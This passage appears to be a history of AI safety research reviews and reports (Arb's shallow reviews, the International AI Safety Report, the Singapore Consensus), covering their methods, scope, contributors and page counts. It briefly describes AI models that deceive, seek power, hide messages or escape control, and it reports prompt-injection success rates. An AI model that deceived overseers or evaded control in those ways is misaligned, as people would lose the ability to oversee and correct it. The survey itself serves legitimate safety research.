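Each entry in the series follows a template. The 2023 version had a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, some names, an estimate of full-time staff, the year's outputs, critiques, funders and resources. It also had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, such as whether a group had trustworthy leadership and could keep secrets. Gavin gave each group a question mark instead of scores to remind readers how little people in the field knew about one another. The team dropped the line in 2024 because they had made their point and the line was clutter.

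In its place they added three classifications. One is the target case, which records how difficult the researchers expect alignment to be. The team took it from a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, which Ngo calls average, models' written reasoning reflects their real reasoning, and deception is hard for them without practice. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people from the start and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case lies between the two.

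Another classification, by broad approach, also comes from Ngo. Engineering improves outputs by trial and error, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside a model. The team added a fourth category for mathematical and philosophical work that supplies concepts to the other three.

Finally, the team guessed which of thirteen basic problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The list comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to the difficulty of making a system corrigible. These guesses may differ from what the researchers would say about their own work.

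The entry for weak-to-strong generalisation shows how the template works. Researchers on this agenda use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) sets out the theory of change in three steps:

1. Find techniques that supervise a more capable model better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of outputs guide the training.
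2. Track whether these techniques fail as models become more capable.
3. Keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying weak oversight and measuring where it breaks down.

The entry lists the agenda's approach as engineering and its target case as average, which means the work is intended for a world where alignment is fairly manageable. It also gives three names, an estimate of 2 to 20 people working on the agenda full-time, and four papers.

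Those four papers have 21 authors in total, including only two of the three people named, who both worked on the same paper. The names are therefore a starting point for contacting a researcher, but they give little indication of who did most of the work. The list of outputs also does not separate successes from warnings. A reader who only counted papers would count *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* in the agenda's favour, although its title describes a problem with using one model to supervise another.

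This entry's history also shows how the series moved away from organisations. Its counterpart in 2023 was OpenAI's Superalignment team, with an estimated 30 staff and about $100 million worth of computing power. In 2024 the heading included both the team's name and the method's. A reader objected that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the team and its leaders had left. A co-author replied that others were continuing the work, and the reader agreed that the agenda was "very much alive". By 2025 only the method's name remained. Arb Research described its agendas that year as generally "less charisma-based and more about solution type".

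### From four classes to seven

The 2023 edition sorted agendas into four main classes, plus a group for labs that worked on many things. "Understand existing models" covered evaluations, interpretability and research on how models learn. "Control the thing" covered ways to change or constrain a model's behaviour, and AI control was only a small part of it. "Make AI solve it" was mainly scalable oversight. "Theory" covered agency, corrigibility and cooperation between systems.

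| Edition | Top-level classes, in order |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory; labs with miscellaneous efforts |
| 2024 | Understand existing models; control the thing; safety by design; make AI solve it; theory; miscellaneous |
| 2025 | Labs; black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals |

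In 2025 Arb Research replaced the first two classes, which had divided research by whether its purpose was to understand a model or control it, with two classes based on method. Black-box work deals with a model's behaviour from the outside, and white-box work looks at what happens inside. Arb Research also added a class for research on groups of interacting AI systems, and one for evaluations because there were so many of them. Not counting the list of labs, this makes seven classes of agenda.

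An agenda could therefore change class even if the research did not change. Activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to steer its outputs, had two entries in 2023, one under understanding and one under control. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed it only under control. In 2025 it moved to white-box safety, which Arb also labels "Interpretability".

Guaranteed safe AI moved between classes even more often. This agenda aims to build systems whose outputs come with a proof, or at least a numerical guarantee, that they meet a safety specification. The 2023 edition listed its forerunners under theory, in a group called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". It moved to control in 2024 and to safety by construction in 2025. Changes in the size of a class between editions therefore reflect the reviewers' sorting as well as the researchers' work.

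The team was also dissatisfied with its categories. In 2024 it noticed that much of the "juiciest" work had ended up under miscellaneous, and concluded that either its classification was wrong or a tree was the wrong structure. In 2025 it kept a tree but allowed work to appear on several branches.

The review's content also did not quite match its stated scope. Arb said that it ignored misuse and tests of general capabilities, but the review had entries on tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and on measuring progress towards AGI.

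### Objections and replies

One commenter told the authors not to publish the review because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The authors disagreed but put a warning near the top of the 2024 edition that "activity is not the same as progress". They did not judge the quality of individual agendas and kept most of their opinions for an editorial. By 2025 the editorial had grown to about 6,000 words, and they published it separately.

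The editorials also started arguments. The 2024 editorial described a continuing turn in the field from alignment towards control. One reader called this giving up, arguing that a system smarter than its overseers that wants to be free will always find a way out. Another saw control as a wider margin of safety. In this reader's view, it might catch a model only just capable of escaping, and it would let people do useful work, including alignment research, with models that would otherwise be too capable to risk using.

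The team acknowledged that its reviews were shallow by putting the word in the title. The 2025 review had about 70 agendas and some 800 links, so at two hours per agenda the team could spend at most ten or eleven minutes on each link, on average. The team defended this approach by saying it wanted to help readers find the right people to ask for "actual information". It also warned that the absence of a paper or researcher from the review was not strong evidence that they did not matter.

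Like Larks, they relied on readers to correct mistakes. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar, had an entry in 2023 but not in 2024. They added one after he pointed this out. The head of Dovetail, a small group working on the mathematics of agency, corrected the group's listed name, target case and staff size.

Other corrections had less effect. In 2024 one reader complained that the review listed a post by Nate Soares as a critique of guaranteed safe AI when the post only summarised the plan. The reader had copied the complaint from the comments on the 2023 edition, because the error was still there a year later. The same reader wanted another critique, by Adam Gleave, removed because it gave no reasons. One author replied that the critique was worth keeping because it came from someone contributing to the project, and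 added a short summary of the reader's response in a footnote.

The categories also came from inside the field. The template uses a list of basic problems by Dalrymple, a leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, who wrote it as part of an explanation of how he hopes to solve them. The list does not fit every agenda. The largest agenda in the review, with an estimated staff of more than 1,000, was iterative alignment, the routine work of improving a model's outputs through feedback. On these problems, its entry has only the comment that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing".

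The authors tried to reduce the bias. In 2024 they replaced the older name for that agenda, "prosaic alignment", because they thought a label should be acceptable to the people it describes. They also searched more widely for academic work each year. Still, Arb Research admitted in 2025 that it mostly found work on problems that people already knew how to write papers about. The review includes work by many of the people it thanks, among them Byrnes, Casper and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. These people were well placed to notice mistakes about their own agendas, but less likely to notice that an unfamiliar one was missing.

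Finally, the template gives huge and tiny efforts the same kind of entry. In 2024, iterative alignment and "boundaries" each had one entry, though "boundaries", an attempt to formalise the separation between an agent and its surroundings, had an estimated staff of half a person. The 2023 review had suggested that readers judge each effort's size by its staff numbers and funding.

Neither figure was very reliable. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from more than 1,000 people in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, and the team did not explain the change. Funding was even harder to estimate. The 2024 edition listed $4 billion in announced funding for Anthropic, but the team did not know what share went to safety, and it stopped collecting such figures in 2025.

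In 2024 a reader asked for a "living document" that researchers could update themselves. Arb published its data and code with the 2025 edition and said it was considering continuous updates instead of an annual review. No 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026, but the first three editions all came out in November or December.

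## 2023 to 2026: governments commission a scientific report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montréal who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He started with a mandate, a staff and a deadline, unlike Larks's reviews and the shallow reviews, which individuals had started because they saw a gap.

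The British government first announced the project as the "State of the Science Report", according to the news article *30 countries to contribute to International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The name changed to the International AI Safety Report with the first full edition. In February 2024 the government published the project's rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (UK government, 2024). In a press release, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, as one inspiration for the project.

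Under these rules, the writers had to synthesise the scientific literature on what AI can do and what risks it poses, without recommending policies. Because the field moves quickly, they could cite high-quality work that had not been peer reviewed. Bengio limited the report to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that writes code and answers medical questions but excludes a program that only plays chess. General-purpose AI had advanced especially fast, and researchers knew less about its risks.

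### From first draft to final wording

The rules left most decisions to one person. As Chair, Bengio had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The 2024 rules and the account that Bengio and colleagues give of their work on the 2026 edition suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The Chair sets the scope and chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, most of them academics.
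2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
3. A panel of government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a combined draft.
4. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers and the Chair adopt the suggestions they consider appropriate.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. The Chair tries to bring its members to agreement and decides the question himself if he cannot. Members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

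The rules on disputes applied only to the interim and full versions of the first report, and the government was supposed to review them before any further report. The government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (UK government, 2024) lists a new set of panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. The 2026 panel probably worked under much the same terms, since Bengio and colleagues again describe its role as giving technical feedback only.

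A government could choose its nominee, comment on drafts through that person, and record a disagreement. The rules did not let it choose writers, vote on a passage or veto publication. Governments have far more power over the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

Only one nominee used the right to dissent in the interim report of May 2024. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland objected that its tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and how regulation could reduce the harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) printed both objections under the heading "Differing views",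 with no reply. Neither of the later full editions has a section with that heading, though dissent could also go in a footnote.

Britain had more influence than the other governments because it hosted the secretariat. Of the fourteen people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition, nine came from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advised the Chair on which writers to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found it a long-term international home. Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that Britain accept the scientists' complete independence.

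The interim report had 16 writers, the January 2025 edition had 29, and the 2026 edition had 33, only 13 of whom had written for the previous edition. Four people wrote for all three, including Stephen Casper, who also reviewed part of the 2025 shallow review. None of the 2026 writers listed a company that develops advanced AI as their employer. One worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder set up by the British government.

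Several contributors to the report came from the groups that volunteers had been reviewing. The 2026 writers include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Larks covered in 2021, and of Apollo Research, which the 2024 shallow review covered. The informal reviewers include Adam Gleave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2018 had sent Larks a list of publications he had missed. David Dalrymple was a senior adviser on the first two editions, and the shallow reviews use his list of basic problems to classify research. The institutional report and the volunteer reviews therefore drew on overlapping groups of experts, and differed more in who made the final decisions and whom the writers were trying to help.

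### Five publications in 21 months

The interim report came out six months after Bletchley, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio admitted that the short schedule had left important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. He wanted the next edition to draw on more of the literature and sometimes to be more explicit about how well a study's methods supported its findings.

The British had planned the full edition for the end of 2024, but it came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) added a section on open-weight models and gave more space to gaps in the evidence. After the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, but before the report came out, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3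 achieved a breakthrough that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. He described the results in a two-page note at the front and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his team finished the main text.

In late 2025 the team began publishing shorter "key updates" between full editions, because the field was changing too fast for a single yearly report. The first came out in October as part of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and covered capabilities and risks. It reported that the best AI systems could complete tasks that take people more than two hours with a 50% success rate, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. By May 2026 METR, the research group that maintains this measure, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

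The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed in November. It surveys technical safeguards and how companies and governments were starting to turn them into formal procedures. Of the five publications, it focuses most on research on making AI safer. It groups methods by whether developers apply them while training a model, while building it into a product or after release. It leaves societal resilience for the 2026 edition.

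Bengio and colleagues discuss the threat of prompt injection, in which someone gives a model an input designed to get around its safeguards. They report that developers had improved their defences and attacks were succeeding less often, but that an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time.

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. It had 220 pages, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (Transformer), an interview published at its launch. The January 2025 edition had 298, according to *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* (Global Relay). The new edition had more contributors but a narrower scope. It also included scenarios and forecasts based on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, to show policymakers a range of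 possible futures.

### The space given to technical research

Like the interim report, each full edition covers what AI can do, then its risks, then ways to manage them. Bengio's teams grouped research by purpose rather than by organisation or agenda, so an agenda with several uses may appear in several places, and one with no demonstrated use may be hard to find.

The table below gives rough page counts based on the reports' tables of contents. The counts run from the introduction to the end of the last chapter and exclude the summaries, conclusion, glossary and references. For the interim report, the third column combines a chapter on assessing AI models with one on technical ways to reduce risk.

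| Edition | Main text | Chapters on assessing and managing risk | Mainly technical sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 68 pages | 22 pages (32%) | 18 pages (26%) |
| January 2025 | 189 pages | 57 pages (30%) | 33 pages (17%) |
| February 2026 | 132 pages | 50 pages (38%) | 18 pages (14%) |

For January 2025, the last column covers sections 3.3 (identifying and assessing risks) and 3.4 (reducing and monitoring them), which together take up about a sixth of the main text. For 2026, it covers the sections on technical safeguards and on open-weight models.

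The sections do not match across editions, so the figures do not show that Bengio's team was losing interest in technical research. The January 2025 edition covered tests of models in section 3.3. The 2026 edition moved much of this material to a section on risk management practices, alongside companies' internal procedures. Including all 15 pages of that section raises the technical share for 2026 from 14 to 25 per cent. Two other changes affect the comparison in opposite directions. The 2025 figure includes six pages on protecting privacy, a subject outside the scope of the 2026 edition, but leaves out eight pages on open-weight models, which were then in the chapter on risks.

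Risk management as a whole takes up a larger share of the 2026 report, partly because the report has a new eight-page section on societal resilience and covers organisational practices in more detail. The share also rose because the report's scope was narrower. The risk chapter shrank from 96 pages to 52, which shortened the whole text.

### Thirty countries, then twenty-nine

Thirty countries and three international bodies (the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD) backed the January 2025 edition of the report. Some accounts describe all 33 as governments. Bengio and colleagues list 29 nations and the same three bodies for 2026.

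| Edition | Contributing experts | Countries with a nominee | Other bodies with a nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 75 | 30 | EU, UN |
| January 2025 | 96 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 | EU, UN, OECD |

The United States was the country that left the panel. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, had been a member for the first two editions. In July 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (UK government) still listed an American nominee as a panel member: Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. In November, the second key update still put the number of countries at 30. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition.

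It is unclear why the Trump administration left the panel. Its opposition to restrictions on AI is a plausible explanation, but this is an inference from its general policy, not a reason it gave.

Governments that backed the report nominated advisers, who were also expected to promote the findings at home, but the governments did not sign the text. Each edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the supporting governments, the writers, the advisers or even the Chair. In the first two editions, the experts added that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". A statement in the report is therefore one that the Chair was willing to publish after review, not necessarily one that 30 governments or 100 experts each accepted.

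The American departure probably changed the text very little, because it removed one adviser from a panel that could not overrule the Chair. Nine of the 33 writers in 2026 worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the review. The loss was mainly political, since most of the leading AI companies are American and the report is meant to give governments a shared basis for decisions.

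### Scope, independence and caution

Seoighe had asked for broader coverage of AI's effects on society, but in 2026 Bengio's team narrowed the report to frontier risks. The team dropped its separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, which had filled 29 of the 96 pages on risks in the January 2025 edition. It also dropped those on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, which had filled another nine pages.

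The change followed a long consultation, and Bengio gave two reasons for it: careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new UN panel. The governments at Bletchley had also said that frontier AI posed particular safety risks. But their declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, so the mandate could have supported either a narrow or a broad report. The writers left bias for others to cover, but a policymaker who reads only the 2026 edition may think it is a minor problem.

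At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio told Transformer that the media and the public paid too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or to keep politicians in power. He was talking about public debate, not his own report, but the previous edition had a five-page section on market concentration and the new one had no such section. So although Bengio had the final say, his views on a subject did not determine how much space it got.

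Critics could also question the report's independence from industry. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had made most of the recent advances in AI and also researched how to reduce its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, and eighteen, including OpenAI for the first time, reviewed the next. They could comment but had no power over the final text.

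It is harder to avoid relying on companies for facts. The figures on prompt injection in the second key update came from AI developers, as did much of the evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Three developers added safeguards in 2025 because, based on their internal tests, they could not rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon. Independent writers can point out the limits of such evidence, but they often have no other source.

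Bengio's own position raises the question of whether the report is one-sided. He has warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and the 2026 edition lists him at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI systems. In the interview with Transformer, he took care to separate his opinions as a researcher from his role as Chair. He also appointed senior advisers with very different views, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote much of that criticism, was a writer on both full editions. Including people with such different views is a real check on one-sidedness, although the advisers could only advise.

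The report's caution has drawn fewer formal objections, but it limits what readers can do with the text. The interim edition, for example, reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. This was little help to a minister setting a budget. The scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition partly address this problem by showing how far apart the possibilities are. Bengio defends the caution by saying that choosing between policies is not the scientists' job. He told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

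The line between findings and advice is not always clear, however. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second key update that combining several imperfect safeguards can offer much stronger protection than relying on one. This finding has an obvious practical implication, and IISD's summary of the 2026 edition said that the report "recommends" such layering. Similarly, the report does not rank research agendas, but policymakers may still treat a long or favourable passage about one as a reason to fund it. A separate group in Singapore did recommend research.

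### A second panel at the United Nations

The UN panel that Bengio mentioned published its first findings on 1 July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up the year before, with 40 members and two co-chairs, Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) covers seven areas, including human rights, culture and the environment, so it includes much of what Bengio's team had dropped. It also assesses the opportunities AI offers. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations), governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative support, but they could not agree on detailed working rules for the panel. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) had suggested winning political support through an advisory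 council that could change the panel's wording by a two-thirds vote. In Bengio's original project, only the Chair could settle the wording. The two projects also share some of their people. Bengio leads the other series, and Mila reports that several members of its community helped with the UN document. Both projects warn that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because they share so much of their leadership.

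## 2025 and 2026: the Singapore Consensus sets research priorities

The International AI Safety Report sets out what researchers know about the risks of AI and how to manage them, but it does not recommend which research to fund next. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists to draw up a list of research priorities. The organisers published the Singapore Consensus that May and a longer second edition in July 2026.

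The hosts had regional reasons for wanting the list. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, argued that people in Southeast Asia would keep using AI only if they could trust it. The officials wanted researchers to consider the region's needs early, and they hoped the document would give neighbouring governments a common language for cooperating on research and regulation.

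The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also argues that safety research helps people use AI with confidence and leaves more room for innovation, because it makes a public backlash less likely. A company or government that opposes regulation could accept this argument, which probably made it easier to bring competitors together.

### From draft to publication in 2025

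Eight academics formed the planning committee. Dawn Song and Stuart Russell came from Berkeley, Max Tegmark from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj from Mila. Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Tegmark was also one of five writing coordinators, along with Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and two IMDA officials.

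According to Song and colleagues, the work went roughly as follows:

1. The committee prepared a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities.
2. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the conference and asked for comments.
3. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss it.
4. The writers revised the text over several rounds as participants commented in writing and in person.
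5. The final version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

Most of the text was probably written before the participants met, since twelve days is a short time for more than 100 people to agree on one. They may still have changed a good deal of it, but outsiders cannot check because the published document includes neither the draft nor the comments. By contrast, readers of Larks's reviews and the shallow reviews can find objections under the posts, including those the reviewers rejected.

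### Thirteen frameworks and no volunteer review

Song and colleagues name 13 "research prioritisation frameworks" that they drew on, in addition to the International AI Safety Report. Two came from public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute's priorities for a grant programme, and guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Three came from companies: Anthropic's recommended research directions, Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence safe, and OpenAI's account of how it approaches safety and alignment.

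Groups of researchers, some of them company employees, wrote the other eight. Four are broad surveys or lists of problems. Usman Anwar's group covered the challenges of making language models safe, Jiaming Ji's covered alignment, Bo Li's covered trustworthy AI, and Dan Hendrycks's listed unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Anka Reuel's group listed open problems in technical AI governance, meaning tools that help others check and oversee AI developers. The last three are about risks: an article in *Science* by Bengio and others on extreme risks, a catalogue of harms from language models by Laura Weidinger's group, and a database of AI risks.

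None of the 13 is a volunteer review. The document's 148 references include neither Larks's series nor the shallow reviews, although the second shallow review had come out a few months earlier. The most similar work it cites is a 2017 map of the field that Richard Mallah made for a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

One possible reason is that the committee wanted documents that listed the problems needing work, whereas a shallow review mainly records who is working on what. Another is that it preferred sources governments would recognise. The text gives no explanation, so it is impossible to say which mattered more.

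The omission also matters less because people from the groups that volunteers had reviewed took part. The 2025 contributors include Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Adam Gleave of FAR and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The references include MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility, so work that volunteers had followed for years could inform the document without their reviews.

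### Three parts from safety engineering

Larks sorted research by organisation, and the 2025 shallow review sorted it largely by method. Song and colleagues sorted it by the stage in a system's life at which people would use the research.

The first part, risk assessment, covers estimating how severe and how likely a harm is, and developers use the results to decide whether to build or release a system. Development covers making the system safe as it is built, and control covers monitoring the finished system and intervening when it goes wrong. Together the parts follow defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back one another up. Each part also refers readers to the matching chapter of the International AI Safety Report.

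The part on development follows the sequence that safety engineers use for other machines. Suppose a bank is building a chatbot for its customers:

- In specification, the bank defines the behaviour it wants, for example that the chatbot must never reveal one customer's balance to another.
- In validation, it asks whether that rule is the right one. It might find that the rule shuts out a carer who has legal authority to manage someone's account.
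- In design and implementation, engineers choose the training data, train the model and connect it to the bank's other software.
- In verification, testers check whether the finished chatbot obeys the rule, even when a user tries to trick it.

Validation means checking that a system is the right one to build, while verification means checking that the team built it correctly. Because the mistake was in the bank's rule, a chatbot could pass every test of that rule and still fail the carer.

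The idea of control also comes from engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off, and then repeats the process. Song and colleagues apply this kind of feedback loop to AI. They also cite cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's law that, to guarantee safety, a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. This is a problem for anyone hoping to control an AI system more capable than its operators.

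Organizing research by stage shows people who build or regulate systems what they could do before and after release. It is less helpful to new researchers, because someone interested in the inner workings of models, for instance, would have to look under both verification and monitoring.

### Research that rivals can share

Companies and countries compete to build better AI, so they have reasons to keep their research secret. Song and colleagues argue that these reasons are weak for some safety research and information, which they call "areas of mutual interest" because developers would share it widely out of self-interest. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and others on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical safety.

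The argument is that some safety research gives competitors little commercial advantage, and that when a system causes harm or helps a criminal, the damage spreads beyond one company or country. A developer that shares such research therefore loses little and is safer when others use it.

The first example in the document is a risk threshold, a test result at which a developer agrees to take extra precautions. Two companies could agree that a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards, without telling each other how they built their models. Another example is a warning. A company that discovers its new system could help criminals anywhere might tell others so they can prepare.

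However, a single piece of research can include some parts that are safe to share and others that are not. Testers checking whether a model can help with a biological attack have to find ways to draw out its most dangerous abilities. The results may be safe to share, but Song and colleagues warn that the methods may not be, since someone else could use them to get more dangerous help from a model.

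The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added new examples of how developers could cooperate. They could share filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse material from training data, because no developer benefits from having this material. They could also agree on common ways to identify AI agents online, which would work only if most of the industry used them.

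The most ambitious example is trusted chips, which would let the owner of a data centre prove who is running what and how much computing power they are using, while keeping the details of the model hidden. Two countries that did not trust each other could then check that both were keeping an agreement. Engineers still have to make such tools efficient and build them into existing data centres.

Mutual interest explains why rivals might share a result once they have it, but not why either would pay to produce it. If a good data filter will be free to all, each company would rather wait for a competitor to build it. This free-rider problem is a standard argument for public funding, so it strengthens the case for a list aimed at governments, even though the committees put more weight on self-interest.

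Of these examples, Singapore's politicians have pursued incident reporting most openly. In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed that companies or countries jointly collect information about serious AI incidents, as aircraft manufacturers do. In September 2026 a minister, Tan Kiat How, called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting so that "competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A month later, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

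These speeches show that the host government was promoting the same idea as the scientists it had brought together, but not that the document persuaded anyone else. A company also takes a risk when it reports an accident, because its customers may leave while competitors that don't report keep theirs. A shared scheme that required every company to report could reduce that risk.

### The 2026 edition

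Singapore held the second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, from 13 countries. All eight members of the first committee returned, and six people joined them. The first committee had consisted entirely of academics, but the new members included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. The other new members were Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety.

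The number of writing coordinators rose from five to seven. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI were the lead writers. They updated the 2025 text and sent it to the steering committee and all participants for comment. The page counts below come from the two tables of contents, and those for the main parts exclude introductions, conclusions and references.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
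| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries with participants | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Publication | 8 May | July |
| Risk assessment | 6 pages | 10 pages |
| Development | 11 pages | 14 pages |
| Control | 7 pages | 4 pages |
| Societal resilience | Part of control | 6 pages |
| Companion report on agents | None | 30 pages |

Some of the material in the fourth part, on societal resilience, was already in the 2025 edition, which covered ecosystem monitoring (tracking AI systems and their uses across society) under the heading of control. The 2026 edition moved this topic to the fourth part, which makes control look smaller and resilience larger.

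The 2026 edition also ties its priorities more closely to events. The 2025 edition usually described a topic and then mentioned "frontiers" for future work. Each part of the 2026 edition opens with recent developments and sets out the research needed in response. For example, it reports that chatbots had been involved in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, sometimes by supporting their harmful beliefs. In response, it calls for fast, wide-ranging tests that could find unexpected risks before a model's release.

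Casper and Mindermann also included a note for officials, which regroups the research under seven concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each, they list the directions that "experts judge most urgent". An official can use the note without knowing the difference between validation and verification. They do not rank the concerns or attach a sum of money to any of them.

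The companion report, on managing the risks of AI agents, is almost as long as the four main parts together. It sets out ten principles. Three are for designing an agent (least privilege, traceable identity and auditability), three are for testing and releasing it (validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability), and four are for running it (runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight).

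The 2026 document keeps much of the earlier main text. Its introduction, for example, still places areas of mutual interest in "sections 1-3", although the document now has four parts and discusses shared incident reporting in the fourth. The many newcomers in 2026 were therefore commenting on a text whose structure an earlier group had largely settled.

### Who was on the two lists

The 2025 edition names 113 participants and the 2026 edition names 120, counting each person once. Another count by employer might differ slightly from the one below, because a few people had two employers or worked somewhere hard to classify.

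| Type of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 47 (42%) | 36 (30%) |
| Non-profits | 26 (23%) | 42 (35%) |
| Public bodies | 21 (19%) | 20 (17%) |
| Companies | 19 (17%) | 22 (18%) |

Non-profits replaced universities and research institutes as the largest group, but part of the change comes from listing the same people under different affiliations. Tegmark is listed under MIT in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute in 2026. Hendrycks's listing changes from the company xAI to the Center for AI Safety, and Cyrus Hodes's changes from an investment firm to the non-profit AI Safety Connect. The 2026 list also includes the secretariat, which adds two more non-profit employees. These five people account for almost a third of the non-profit group's increase of 16.

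Much of the fall in researchers came from two universities. Six people from MIT were listed in 2025 and none in 2026, while Tsinghua went from eight to three. But Casper, for example, had moved from MIT to Harvard, so he still counts as a university researcher.

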